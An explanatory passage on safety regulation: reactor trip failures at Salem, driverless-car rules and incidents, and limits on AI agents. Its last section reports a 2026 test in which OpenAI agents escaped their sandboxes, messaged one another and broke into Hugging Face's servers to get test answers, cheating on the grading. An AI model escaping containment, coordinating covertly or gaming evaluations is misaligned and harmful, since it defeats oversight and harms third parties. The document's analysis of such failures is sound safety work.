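Friction had jammed the undervoltage devices. Dircks lists dirt, wear, corrosion and poor lubrication among the possible causes, which probably accumulated. The utility had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. In 1974 their manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended inspecting and cleaning such breakers every six months and lightly lubricating the device, but the utility said it did not know about this advice.

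Salem's operator had other warnings. A breaker on the second reactor failed a test in August 1982, and one failed during a real shutdown in January 1983. Staff then cleaned and lubricated the devices on Unit 1 with a Westinghouse representative supervising. But the list they used to identify safety equipment omitted the breakers, and they classified the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department never reviewed it. The NRC thought improper lubrication during this repair might have contributed to the corrosion.

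Regular testing did not reveal the problem. The utility tested each breaker's undervoltage device every two months and operated the shunt coils weekly. Both breakers worked during shutdowns on 20 February, two days before they failed. Repeated operation may have worn them out faster. Whether the rods dropped depended on set points that engineers had chosen carefully, but also on how someone had filled in a work order the month before.

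### Why different beats duplicate

Two breakers give good protection against a fault that affects one of them at random. Four other plants had reported stuck undervoltage devices before 1983, but only one of the two breakers failed each time, so the reactor could still shut down automatically. Salem's breakers had the same design and had both been neglected, and both jammed at the same time, which engineers call a common cause failure. According to the NRC, a consultant to an official advisory committee had warned in 1969 that such failures could make reactor protection less reliable than earlier analyses suggested.

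The figures in the NRC's analysis of Salem show how much difference a shared cause makes. The analysts gave one breaker and its circuit a 0.15% chance of failing when needed. If the other failed independently at the same rate, the chance of losing both would be

> 0.0015 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.000002

or about one in 440,000. The analysts instead assumed that when one fails, the other has a 19% chance of failing too:

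> 0.0015 × 0.19 ≈ 0.0003

That is about one in 3,500. On these figures, adding the second breaker cuts the chance of a failed shutdown by a factor of about five, while a fully independent breaker would cut it by a factor of nearly 700. A third identical breaker would probably add little, because whatever jams two of them could easily jam the third.

A device that works differently is less likely to share the fault. The manual trip succeeded at Salem because the switch also powered the shunt coils, which could open the breakers even though the undervoltage devices had jammed. If the switch had worked only through the undervoltage devices, the operators would probably have had to find another way to cut the power.

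### The rule of 1984

The NRC and the industry had argued for years about what to do if a reactor failed to shut down after an ordinary disturbance. By 1983 the NRC was considering three draft rules, which roughly corresponded to regulating results, management and means. The staff's draft set results, such as a maximum pressure, and left each plant to show by analysis that it would meet them. A draft from the former chairman Joseph Hendrie relied on a reliability programme at each utility and some required equipment. A group of 22 utilities proposed specific equipment for each make of reactor.

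Minogue (1983) reported in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* that most of the utilities that commented wanted no rule at all. If there had to be a rule, many preferred the equipment list. Most commenters found the staff's draft too open-ended because the analyses could be slow and expensive. Many of these firms preferred to know exactly what they had to buy, although advocates of performance-based rules usually present the freedom to choose the means as a benefit to firms.

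The NRC largely adopted the utilities' approach in June 1984. It explained in the Federal Register that existing trip circuits and breakers were "redundant, but in general identical", so a single cause could disable them all. The new section 50.62 requires every pressurised water reactor, the type used at Salem, to have equipment that is separate and different from the main trip system and that starts a backup water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, different system for dropping the rods. Buying the second set of breakers from another manufacturer is not enough by itself. In 1990 the NRC rejected an industry appeal over a backup system whose trip units resembled those in the main one.

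Westinghouse supplied Salem's reactors, so the rule did not require a second rod-dropping system there, even though Salem's failures had sped up the rule's adoption. The staff wanted one for Westinghouse reactors too, although they expected only a marginal benefit for the cost, and the NRC left the question to a separate proposal. The text in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, still does not require one at Westinghouse plants. Those plants did have to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils, according to NRC's *Issue 75*. This gave the automatic system the second route that had worked for the operators, but both routes still ended at the same breaker.

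A utility that fails to maintain one device may also fail to maintain a backup of a different design. The NRC therefore also required plants to review unplanned shutdowns, classify safety equipment correctly, keep manufacturers' advice up to date and test equipment after maintenance. It left the wider reliability programme voluntary. In the NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), J. Ebersole suggested looking for common causes of failure in all of a reactor's safety systems, not just the one that had failed.

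The record since then is good, but the rule is only partly responsible. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) found no total failure of a protection system since 1984. Automatic shutdowns fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to one every two years after 1997, which alone reduced the risk by a factor of nearly ten. The NRC had urged utilities to reduce these shutdowns but had not required it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* calls the rule "too little, too late" because other measures had already reduced the danger. Failures are too rare for operating experience to establish how reliable the systems are, and the NRC's estimates ranged from about 2 to 57 failures per million demands.

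### When a safety case may rely on a person

The NRC judged the Salem operators' response on 22 February satisfactory and their response on 25 February reasonable. Even so, while developing the 1984 rule, its staff took the view that safety analyses should not rely on operator action, including a manual trip, during the first ten minutes of an accident. After that, analyses could assume operator action if the operators had the necessary information, enough time to assess it and act, and training in the action.

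The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that designers must allow for operators to diagnose an event and respond. If a response is needed sooner, it must be automatic. Germany's simpler 30-minute rule requires automatic systems to control an accident for the first half hour without help from the operators. Operators may act sooner under either rule, but designers cannot assume that they will.

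These periods leave room for less favorable conditions than Salem's, where the operators were already standing at the right panel and the reactor was at low power. In calculations for reactors that fail to shut down, pressure passes the accepted stress limit after 47 to 100 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. The figure for Westinghouse is 100 seconds, so a response in 25 seconds would leave more than a minute to spare. A crew that was elsewhere in the room, or that spent longer doubting the alarms, could have used up that margin.

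The manual switch was still valuable. The NRC's analysts estimated a one-in-430 chance of core damage for each of the two events, assuming that operators would fail to trip the reactor one time in ten. If a manual trip had been impossible, the estimate would have been about one in 43. Both figures may be too high for Salem, because the model did not account for the reactor's low power level.

The NRC has not applied its ten-minute principle everywhere. In boiling water reactors, some failures to shut down would leave operators about two minutes to start injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons. Analysts estimated a 5% to 50% chance of operator error in such emergencies. A larger, automatic injection system would have cut the remaining risk about sevenfold, but it would have cost roughly $24 million per plant, and the NRC required automatic injection only for new plants and those already built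 with the feature. Commissioner Asselstine would have required it for all boiling water reactors.

### An operator-time rule for AI

A rule modelled on nuclear practice could supply the time limit that Article 14 of the EU AI Act lacks. The wording below is an illustration, not an existing proposal:

> A provider may count a human stop as a safeguard against a failure only if the failure takes at least ten minutes to cause serious harm, and unannounced tests show that ordinary overseers can notice it and halt the system within half the time available. For faster failures, an automatic safeguard must be enough on its own. The provider must also supply a manual stop that works through a different mechanism.

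If the regulator defined serious harm as a loss of $5,000, the employee's stop would not count for the faulty purchasing agent. The provider would need an automatic safeguard, such as the payment cap. A person could still be the safeguard for the recruitment tool with weekly rejections if its overseers passed the tests.

Such a rule would let a regulator check the intervention-time inequality. It would still depend on the provider's estimate of how quickly harm develops, which the provider could make too optimistic. The ten-minute figure also comes from reactor control rooms, and there is no particular reason to use it for AI. Aviation regulators, for instance, have assumed that pilots react within seconds. A sound figure for AI would need evidence about how long overseers take to notice faults in the kind of system they supervise.

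The requirement for a different mechanism is easier to apply to AI. If a company uses a second copy of a language model to check the first, a misleading document that causes an error in one copy may cause the same error in the other. A payment limit at the company's bank would not share that weakness, because it does not depend on either copy processing the document correctly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

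A reactor has a few measurable danger signals, and engineers can calculate roughly where danger begins. Many AI systems have nothing similar. An agent that answers customers' emails might give false advice or reveal confidential information while sending the normal number of messages at the normal speed. The company could have another model score each message for risk, but the score would be a judgement about meaning, not a measurement of a physical quantity. If the score often raised false alarms, overseers would also learn to distrust it, as Salem's operators distrusted their panel.

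Reactors also have a known shutdown action, but the plant must keep cooling the fuel after the rods drop because the fuel still produces heat. At least one Salem operator questioned the instruction to stop the turbine without first confirming that the reactor had tripped, because stopping the turbine removes a way of carrying heat away. Engineers can analyse that question once for a given reactor design and write the answer into the procedures. For an AI agent, however, the safe next step depends on what it was doing when it stopped. If it stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, both copies may be incomplete.

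The comparison works best for harms a computer can count. A limit of 100 deleted files a minute, for example, can work much like a set point for water level. Where a regulator has no reliable number as a trigger, automatic shutdown offers little protection, and the law has to rely more on restricting where the system may operate and what it can access.

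## Approved operating conditions: driverless cars

Vehicle regulators have turned the operating envelope into detailed law. Engineers call this envelope the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car can drive itself. The manufacturer declares those conditions, an authority checks the evidence and approves them, and the car must then detect when it is about to leave them. Detection is the hard part, and excluding fog from the approval does nothing if the car can't detect it. The law must also specify whether a person then takes over or the car stops by itself.

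Pulling over and stopping in place have both gone wrong as fallbacks for driverless cars in San Francisco. In 2023 a Cruise car tried to pull over after a collision and dragged a woman along the road. In 2025 Waymo cars sat at intersections during a power cut because too many of them were waiting for an answer from remote staff.

### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed for long periods without driver input. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the UN treaty register lists 57 parties to it. It allows these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping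 place.

Within that ceiling the manufacturer declares a top speed, which depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect an obstacle. For 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, the minimum range is 150 metres. The regulation assumes braking at 5 m/s², so to stop the car needs

> 36.1² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 130 metres

The other 20 metres give the system just over half a second to detect a stationary object and start braking. Few drivers could react that fast even with their eyes on the road, so the regulation makes the system responsible for sudden hazards.

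The driver is the fallback for problems that develop more slowly, such as worsening weather or the end of the motorway. The car issues a "transition demand", a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and must make it more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver does not, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes gently to a standstill, and does not move off without manual input. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre at once.

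At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally aims for, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The system must therefore drive competently for about half a kilometre after demanding that someone take over. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver does nothing. If heavy snow starts suddenly, the car cannot issue the demand in advance and may have to complete the manoeuvre in conditions it is not approved for.

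The regulation treats the driver's availability as another operating condition. The car must detect at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it does not, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. This check establishes that the driver is awake, but not that they have been following the traffic.

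Much of this prescribes means, down to the second. Other parts of the regulation set results. If a slower car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision is longer than

> difference in speed ÷ 12 + 0.35 seconds

with the difference in metres per second. The first term corresponds to braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before braking. At a difference of 10 metres a second the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, provided the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough. An inspector can test that on a track. Where the regulation has no specific test, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", which is much harder to check.

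### UN rules for cars with nobody at the wheel

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles that always have a person in the driver's seat, which robotaxis do not. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two instruments it adopted is UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicle types. It covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a global technical regulation, which suits countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

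The rules take effect some time after adoption. Regulation 157 was adopted on 24 June 2020 and took effect almost seven months later. With a similar interval, Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027.

The new rules rely on a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the technical regulation, under which the manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, keep monitoring and reporting after deployment, and show that the automated driving system can perform the whole driving task.

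A safety case is closer to the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum favour than to a performance-based rule. It suits varied city streets, but the approving authority has the difficult job of finding what the manufacturer left out. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules but called them the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

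### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with who is responsible when nobody is driving. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also vague, and the government has to turn it into principles that officials can apply. According to CMS, the government proposed ten principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September.

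The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself in specified places and circumstances. To qualify, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so they can step in immediately. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity.

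Some authorised vehicles will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but is not driving. This person has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the authorities must pursue the company instead. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance, and loses the immunity if they fail to take over before the handover period ends. The Act therefore removes much of the "moral crumple zone" described earlier, but how much remains depends on the length of the handover period. A person who gets too little time to understand the traffic could become criminally responsible for a situation the car created.

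For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on the way. The operator does not have to be the company that developed the car. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from regulators or to give them false safety information.

Victims can still get compensation when there is immunity from prosecution. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the newer Act extends to authorised vehicles, the car's insurer pays for an accident the car causes while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer under product liability law.

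Most of this framework is not yet operating. The 2018 Act let ministers list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), writing for a law firm, noted in June that the list was still empty. The part of the 2024 Act on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). Until then, no court can rule on how the immunity or the operator's duties apply after a real crash.

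### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have operated in California for years. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published its latest comparison of its cars with human drivers on 24 September 2026. It covers more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
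|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer crashes) |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, as Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described it for the previous update.

The result for injuries is based on many crashes. A reduction of 841, or 82%, implies that human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance and Waymo had about 185. For serious injuries, Waymo's data page for the 220 million miles to March 2026 gives a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected and only three actual. With so few crashes, the true reduction could, allowing for chance, be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99%, though even the low end would be a large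 improvement. The figures are weak evidence about deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

Waymo calculates these figures itself, although Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer reviewed and that the company reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. Quartz also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. An earlier Waymo study, accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and found a similar 92% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians.

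The comparison also measures a whole service, including the software, the approved areas and the remote staff, so lawmakers cannot tell from it how much of the improvement comes from better driving and how much from the operating limits. Waymo can also suspend its service when conditions deteriorate, while many of the people in the benchmark keep driving. The data are therefore decent evidence for operating envelopes, but weaker evidence that the same software would be as safe without one. They also cover only crashes, so they omit cases where a stationary car blocks an ambulance.

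### Cruise: a safe stop that was not safe

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next, drawing on two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
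|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect; the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that slows the car to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car had classified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic could be sensible after a light knock on the side, and Cruise had programmed the car to do so. Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop and does not guarantee that risk is minimal. The car also did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

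An operating envelope offered little protection here. The car was traveling below the 25 mph limit, and Koopman reports no mention of environmental factors as a cause. It misinterpreted a rare event on the kind of street it was built for. Approving the street in advance could not have prevented that unless the authority had also examined how the car would behave after a collision.

Remote staff could not have stopped the car in time either. They connected within five seconds, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. Under that design, a slow answer would have kept the car stopped. One of the investigations conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

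An automatic safeguard that responded to a different signal ended the dragging. The woman's legs made a wheel slip, and the car detected the slip without identifying its cause. Without the safeguard, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. As at Salem, a second mechanism helped because it did not depend on the one that had failed.

Regulation 157 might not have prevented the second movement even if it had applied in California. It requires a car to stay still after a minimum risk manoeuvre, but allows it to drive off automatically after emergency braking. After a collision, the car must respond as traffic law requires, for example by stopping, but it can only do so if its system identifies the collision correctly.

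In early communication with some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not say it had then dragged her, according to Fortune (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash, according to Dan Luu's summary of the investigation.

### Waymo: too many cars waiting for permission

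On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

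Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. It had first claimed that the number of stoppages was confidential. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars operated in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Some accounts of 1,500 stalled robotaxis appear to confuse stops with cars. Not all of the stops involved a dark signal, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

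Even so, at least three cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency workers. A state law, then due to take full effect by July 2026, requires companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

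KQED also reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That ratio can work well on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once, but delays can grow quickly when requests exceed capacity. In a hypothetical case, ten operators who each answer two requests a minute can handle 20 a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 26 arrive, 30% more than the operators can handle, the backlog grows by six a minute. After 20 minutes, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach the front of the queue, which is long enough for a stopped car to block an intersection.

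The power cut also made the requests arrive together. They had a common cause, as with the breakers at Salem, because the cars were running the same software in a city whose traffic lights were out. Planning based on the average number of requests does not account for such surges.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. These changes address a gap in how the envelope worked. A car can handle one dark signal as an ordinary fault. Only the company, with information from the whole fleet, could see that a third of the city was dark and that the cars were approaching the limit of what the remote staff could support. The company therefore has to bear part of the duty to detect the edge of the envelope.

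Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety issue requiring new rules. Koopman disagrees, and said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. His argument is persuasive because a better response to dark signals would help only partly after an earthquake. Debris, closed roads and damaged bridges would raise different questions, again all at once. An earthquake might also disable the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

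### From the driver's seat to the control room

For some decisions, the human fallback has moved from the driver's seat to a control room. Waymo's cars brake and steer by themselves, and the crash data suggest they do it well. But when a car waits at a dark intersection for someone in the control room to answer, that person's judgement is part of how the car drives, even though they never touch the controls.

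Law professor Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* connects this to the engineering scale for automated driving. A level 3 system may depend on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, while a level 4 system must reach a safe condition without one. Smith argues that a car is arguably only level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help in a way that a human driver would not. A car that keeps moving safely or finds a proper place to stop while it waits would qualify as level 4. The classification matters because much of the public believes a robotaxi has no human fallback.

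Remote staff have advantages over a bored person behind the wheel. They respond to specific questions, so they do not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. The car stands still until they answer, so a slow response does not by itself cause a collision. In that sense, they have real control, and more of it than a supervisor who must interrupt a moving machine. However, the stationary car delays everyone behind it.

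They are also much easier for a regulator to overlook. Regulation 157 requires a car to check repeatedly that its driver is available and to issue a takeover demand if it cannot confirm this. An approval based on streets, speeds and weather includes no such check for remote staff. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without those figures, officials could not judge whether the fallback would work in the next emergency.

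A regulator could also make the availability of remote staff an operating condition. The approval might limit how long a car waits for an answer and how long it may stand in a live lane, and let the company decide whether to hire more staff, improve the software or run fewer cars. If waiting times approached the limit, the company would have to withdraw cars before they blocked the streets. It would also have to show that it could do this in a simulated citywide emergency, because normal operation would be a poor test. Britain's operator licence would suit these conditions, because the operator is responsible for dealing with problems during a journey.

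## Limits on what AI agents may do: proposals and the incidents of 2026

An AI agent's operating envelope consists of the accounts it can use, the commands it can give and the amounts it can spend, much as a robotaxi's consists of streets, speeds and weather. The agent's limits should be easier to enforce, because a computer can check each action before carrying it out, whereas a car has to detect conditions such as fog. But in 2026 agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems from test environments that were meant to be closed, and hardly any law yet specifies what an agent's limits must be.

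### What an agent's envelope contains

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into payments, emails or changed files. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that an agent's risks depend on this software and its permissions as well as on the model. A company can give a weak model broad access to its accounts, or give a capable one no authority to act.

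The table applies six common kinds of limit to the purchasing agent described earlier.

| Limit | For the purchasing agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It can order from approved suppliers but cannot open the payroll | Bad orders from approved suppliers |
| Spending and rate limits | $500 a payment, ten payments an hour, $5,000 a day | Losses below the caps |
| Reversible actions first | It places orders that the company can cancel for a day before paying | Actions with no undo, such as an email |
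| Isolation from the internet | It connects only to suppliers' ordering systems | Anything those connections can pass on |
| Expiry | Its access ends every Friday unless an employee renews it | Faults during the week |
| A separate checker | A program outside the model checks every payment | Whatever the program's rules do not cover |

Expiry times get less attention than spending caps, but they deal with faults that nobody notices, because an agent stops when its access expires even if everyone has forgotten about it.

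The limits are hard blocks only if they are enforced outside the model. A model instructed never to pay more than $500 would usually comply, but a misleading document might lead it to disregard the instruction. Nannini and colleagues therefore list "privilege minimization outside the generative model" among the main cybersecurity challenges for firms that build agents.

### One payment, from request to refusal

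Suppose the agent has to reorder printer paper. An email from an unknown sender says that the usual supplier has new bank details. The model treats the email as genuine and tries to pay $480 to the new account.

The model sends a structured request to a gateway, a small program that the model cannot change, instead of contacting the bank. The request names an operation, a payee, an amount and an invoice number. The gateway first confirms that the request comes from this agent and that the agent's access has not expired. It then checks that the request is complete and that the amount is a single figure in dollars.

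The gateway then checks the limits. The payment is below the $500 limit. It would raise the agent's spending for the day from $1,900 to $2,380, which is below the $5,000 limit. The agent has made four of the ten payments it is allowed that hour. However, the account number is not on the list of approved payees, so the gateway refuses the request, records it and returns the reason.

Nothing reaches the bank, and the model cannot pay by another route because a separate program, the credential broker, holds the bank password and uses it only for requests the gateway has approved. An employee can phone the supplier and add the new account to the list, but the agent can't.

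Every check in this sequence is a sum or a comparison with a list, and none required establishing that the email was fraudulent. Zhu and Cai note that structured requests make such checks easier. Some agents instead use a mouse and keyboard, and a click on "Confirm" does not include the amount or recipient for a gateway to check.

After the refusal, the agent might ask an employee for help, or it might look for a way around the rule, such as buying gift cards from an approved supplier. A careful designer would have the gateway suspend the agent after several refusals, because they suggest that something is wrong with either the list or the agent.

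### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

The $500 limit would not prevent a $50,000 loss, because an agent could make 100 payments of $500 in five minutes at 20 payments a minute. Citigroup's London desk likewise capped single orders but not the whole basket. The table shows the most a faulty agent could spend in a day under different limits, if the account held enough money.

| Limits in force | Maximum loss in a day |
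|---|---|
| $500 a payment, at 20 payments a minute | $14.4 million |
| $500 a payment, ten payments an hour | $120,000 |
| The same, with a total of $5,000 a day | $5,000 |
| 20 agents, each with its own $5,000 a day | $100,000 |

A daily cap also starts again every morning, so for a fault that persists

> maximum loss = daily cap × number of agents × days until someone notices

Copies of one agent may well share a fault, and twenty faulty agents could lose $700,000 in a week. A company can keep losses from multiplying with the number of agents by setting one cap for the whole group.

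No company can set limits for agents across its whole industry. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents at different firms may adopt similar strategies without any agreement between the firms, because their developers used similar models and overlapping data. In financial markets, this could cause sudden herd movements even if every firm kept within its own limits.

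The last term of the formula is the time it takes someone to notice a problem, which is the main weakness of a stop button. A cap slows the loss enough for people to keep up with it, but someone still has to check. An expiry time limits this term to, for example, seven days if access must be renewed weekly.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act does not use the term "agent". It regulates AI systems largely by their purpose, so an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices generally is not unless it assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act's stop-button duty and most of its other demanding requirements would therefore not apply to the purchasing agent.

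There is also little official guidance. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents, and its help desk called its thinking about them "only preliminary". A draft European cybersecurity standard covers where to enforce an agent's privileges, but it was still a working document at the time. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An engineer would need the same inventory to write the agent's permissions.

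Nannini and colleagues also describe autonomy as a range, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps alone. A company can adjust which actions need approval. It might let the purchasing agent spend up to $100 without approval in its first month, then raise the limit if the agent's record is good. Someone also has to lower the limit when conditions change, and that person should not be the one whose work the limit slows down.

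Reed and colleagues, writing from a law centre in London, make the stronger claim that a firm cannot rely on a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions. They argue that the agent's scope must be "restricted through technical means" so that it cannot act outside what the firm expected. They base this mainly on data-protection law, which already requires firms to build privacy into their systems. On their reading, using an AI system without such restrictions is itself a breach.

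The two cases they cite for that last step support it only weakly. Britain's data-protection regulator closed its investigation of Snap's chatbot in 2024 after the company improved its risk assessment, and Hamburg's case against the retailer H&M was mainly about notes that managers kept on employees' private lives. Their better evidence is that regulators have refused to accept autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate against the benefit claimants its scoring system flagged, and the Dutch regulator rejected this. But data-protection law covers personal data, so it offers little help when an agent buys $60,000 of unwanted supplies.

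Singapore comes closest to describing a complete envelope. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before using it, decide which actions need human approval, especially irreversible ones, and test and monitor the agent. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible for what their agents do.

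| Source | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law | Technical measures built in from the start | Yes, where the agent handles personal data |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight, cybersecurity and other duties | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Reed and colleagues | Technical limits on the agent's scope | No, a scholarly reading of existing law |
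| Nannini and colleagues | An inventory of actions, and privileges enforced outside the model | No, advice to providers |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools, data and autonomy, with approval for some actions | No, voluntary guidance |

According to Reed and colleagues, firms hesitate to build safeguards that might not meet a regulator's unknown expectations. Close monitoring can also produce evidence against a firm, because it can no longer claim ignorance of a problem that its own records show. A law that requires limits but does not cover monitoring would leave firms with this reason to avoid it.

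### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of an agent's limits is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models, mainly an unreleased one, could exploit software weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

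The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without general internet access. They could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. Agents exploited flaws in the service to get online and to leave messages for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test.

Nobody had told the agents to attack a company, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. They kept going because they had wrongly concluded that the grading would also check how they found it. Some agents that came across the messages declined to take part, but the others continued.

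An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the installation service in early July did not realise how significant this was. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests, and agents were online again by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's alert came three days later. A stop button would have been of little use for about seven weeks, because the people with authority to press it did not know they had a reason to.

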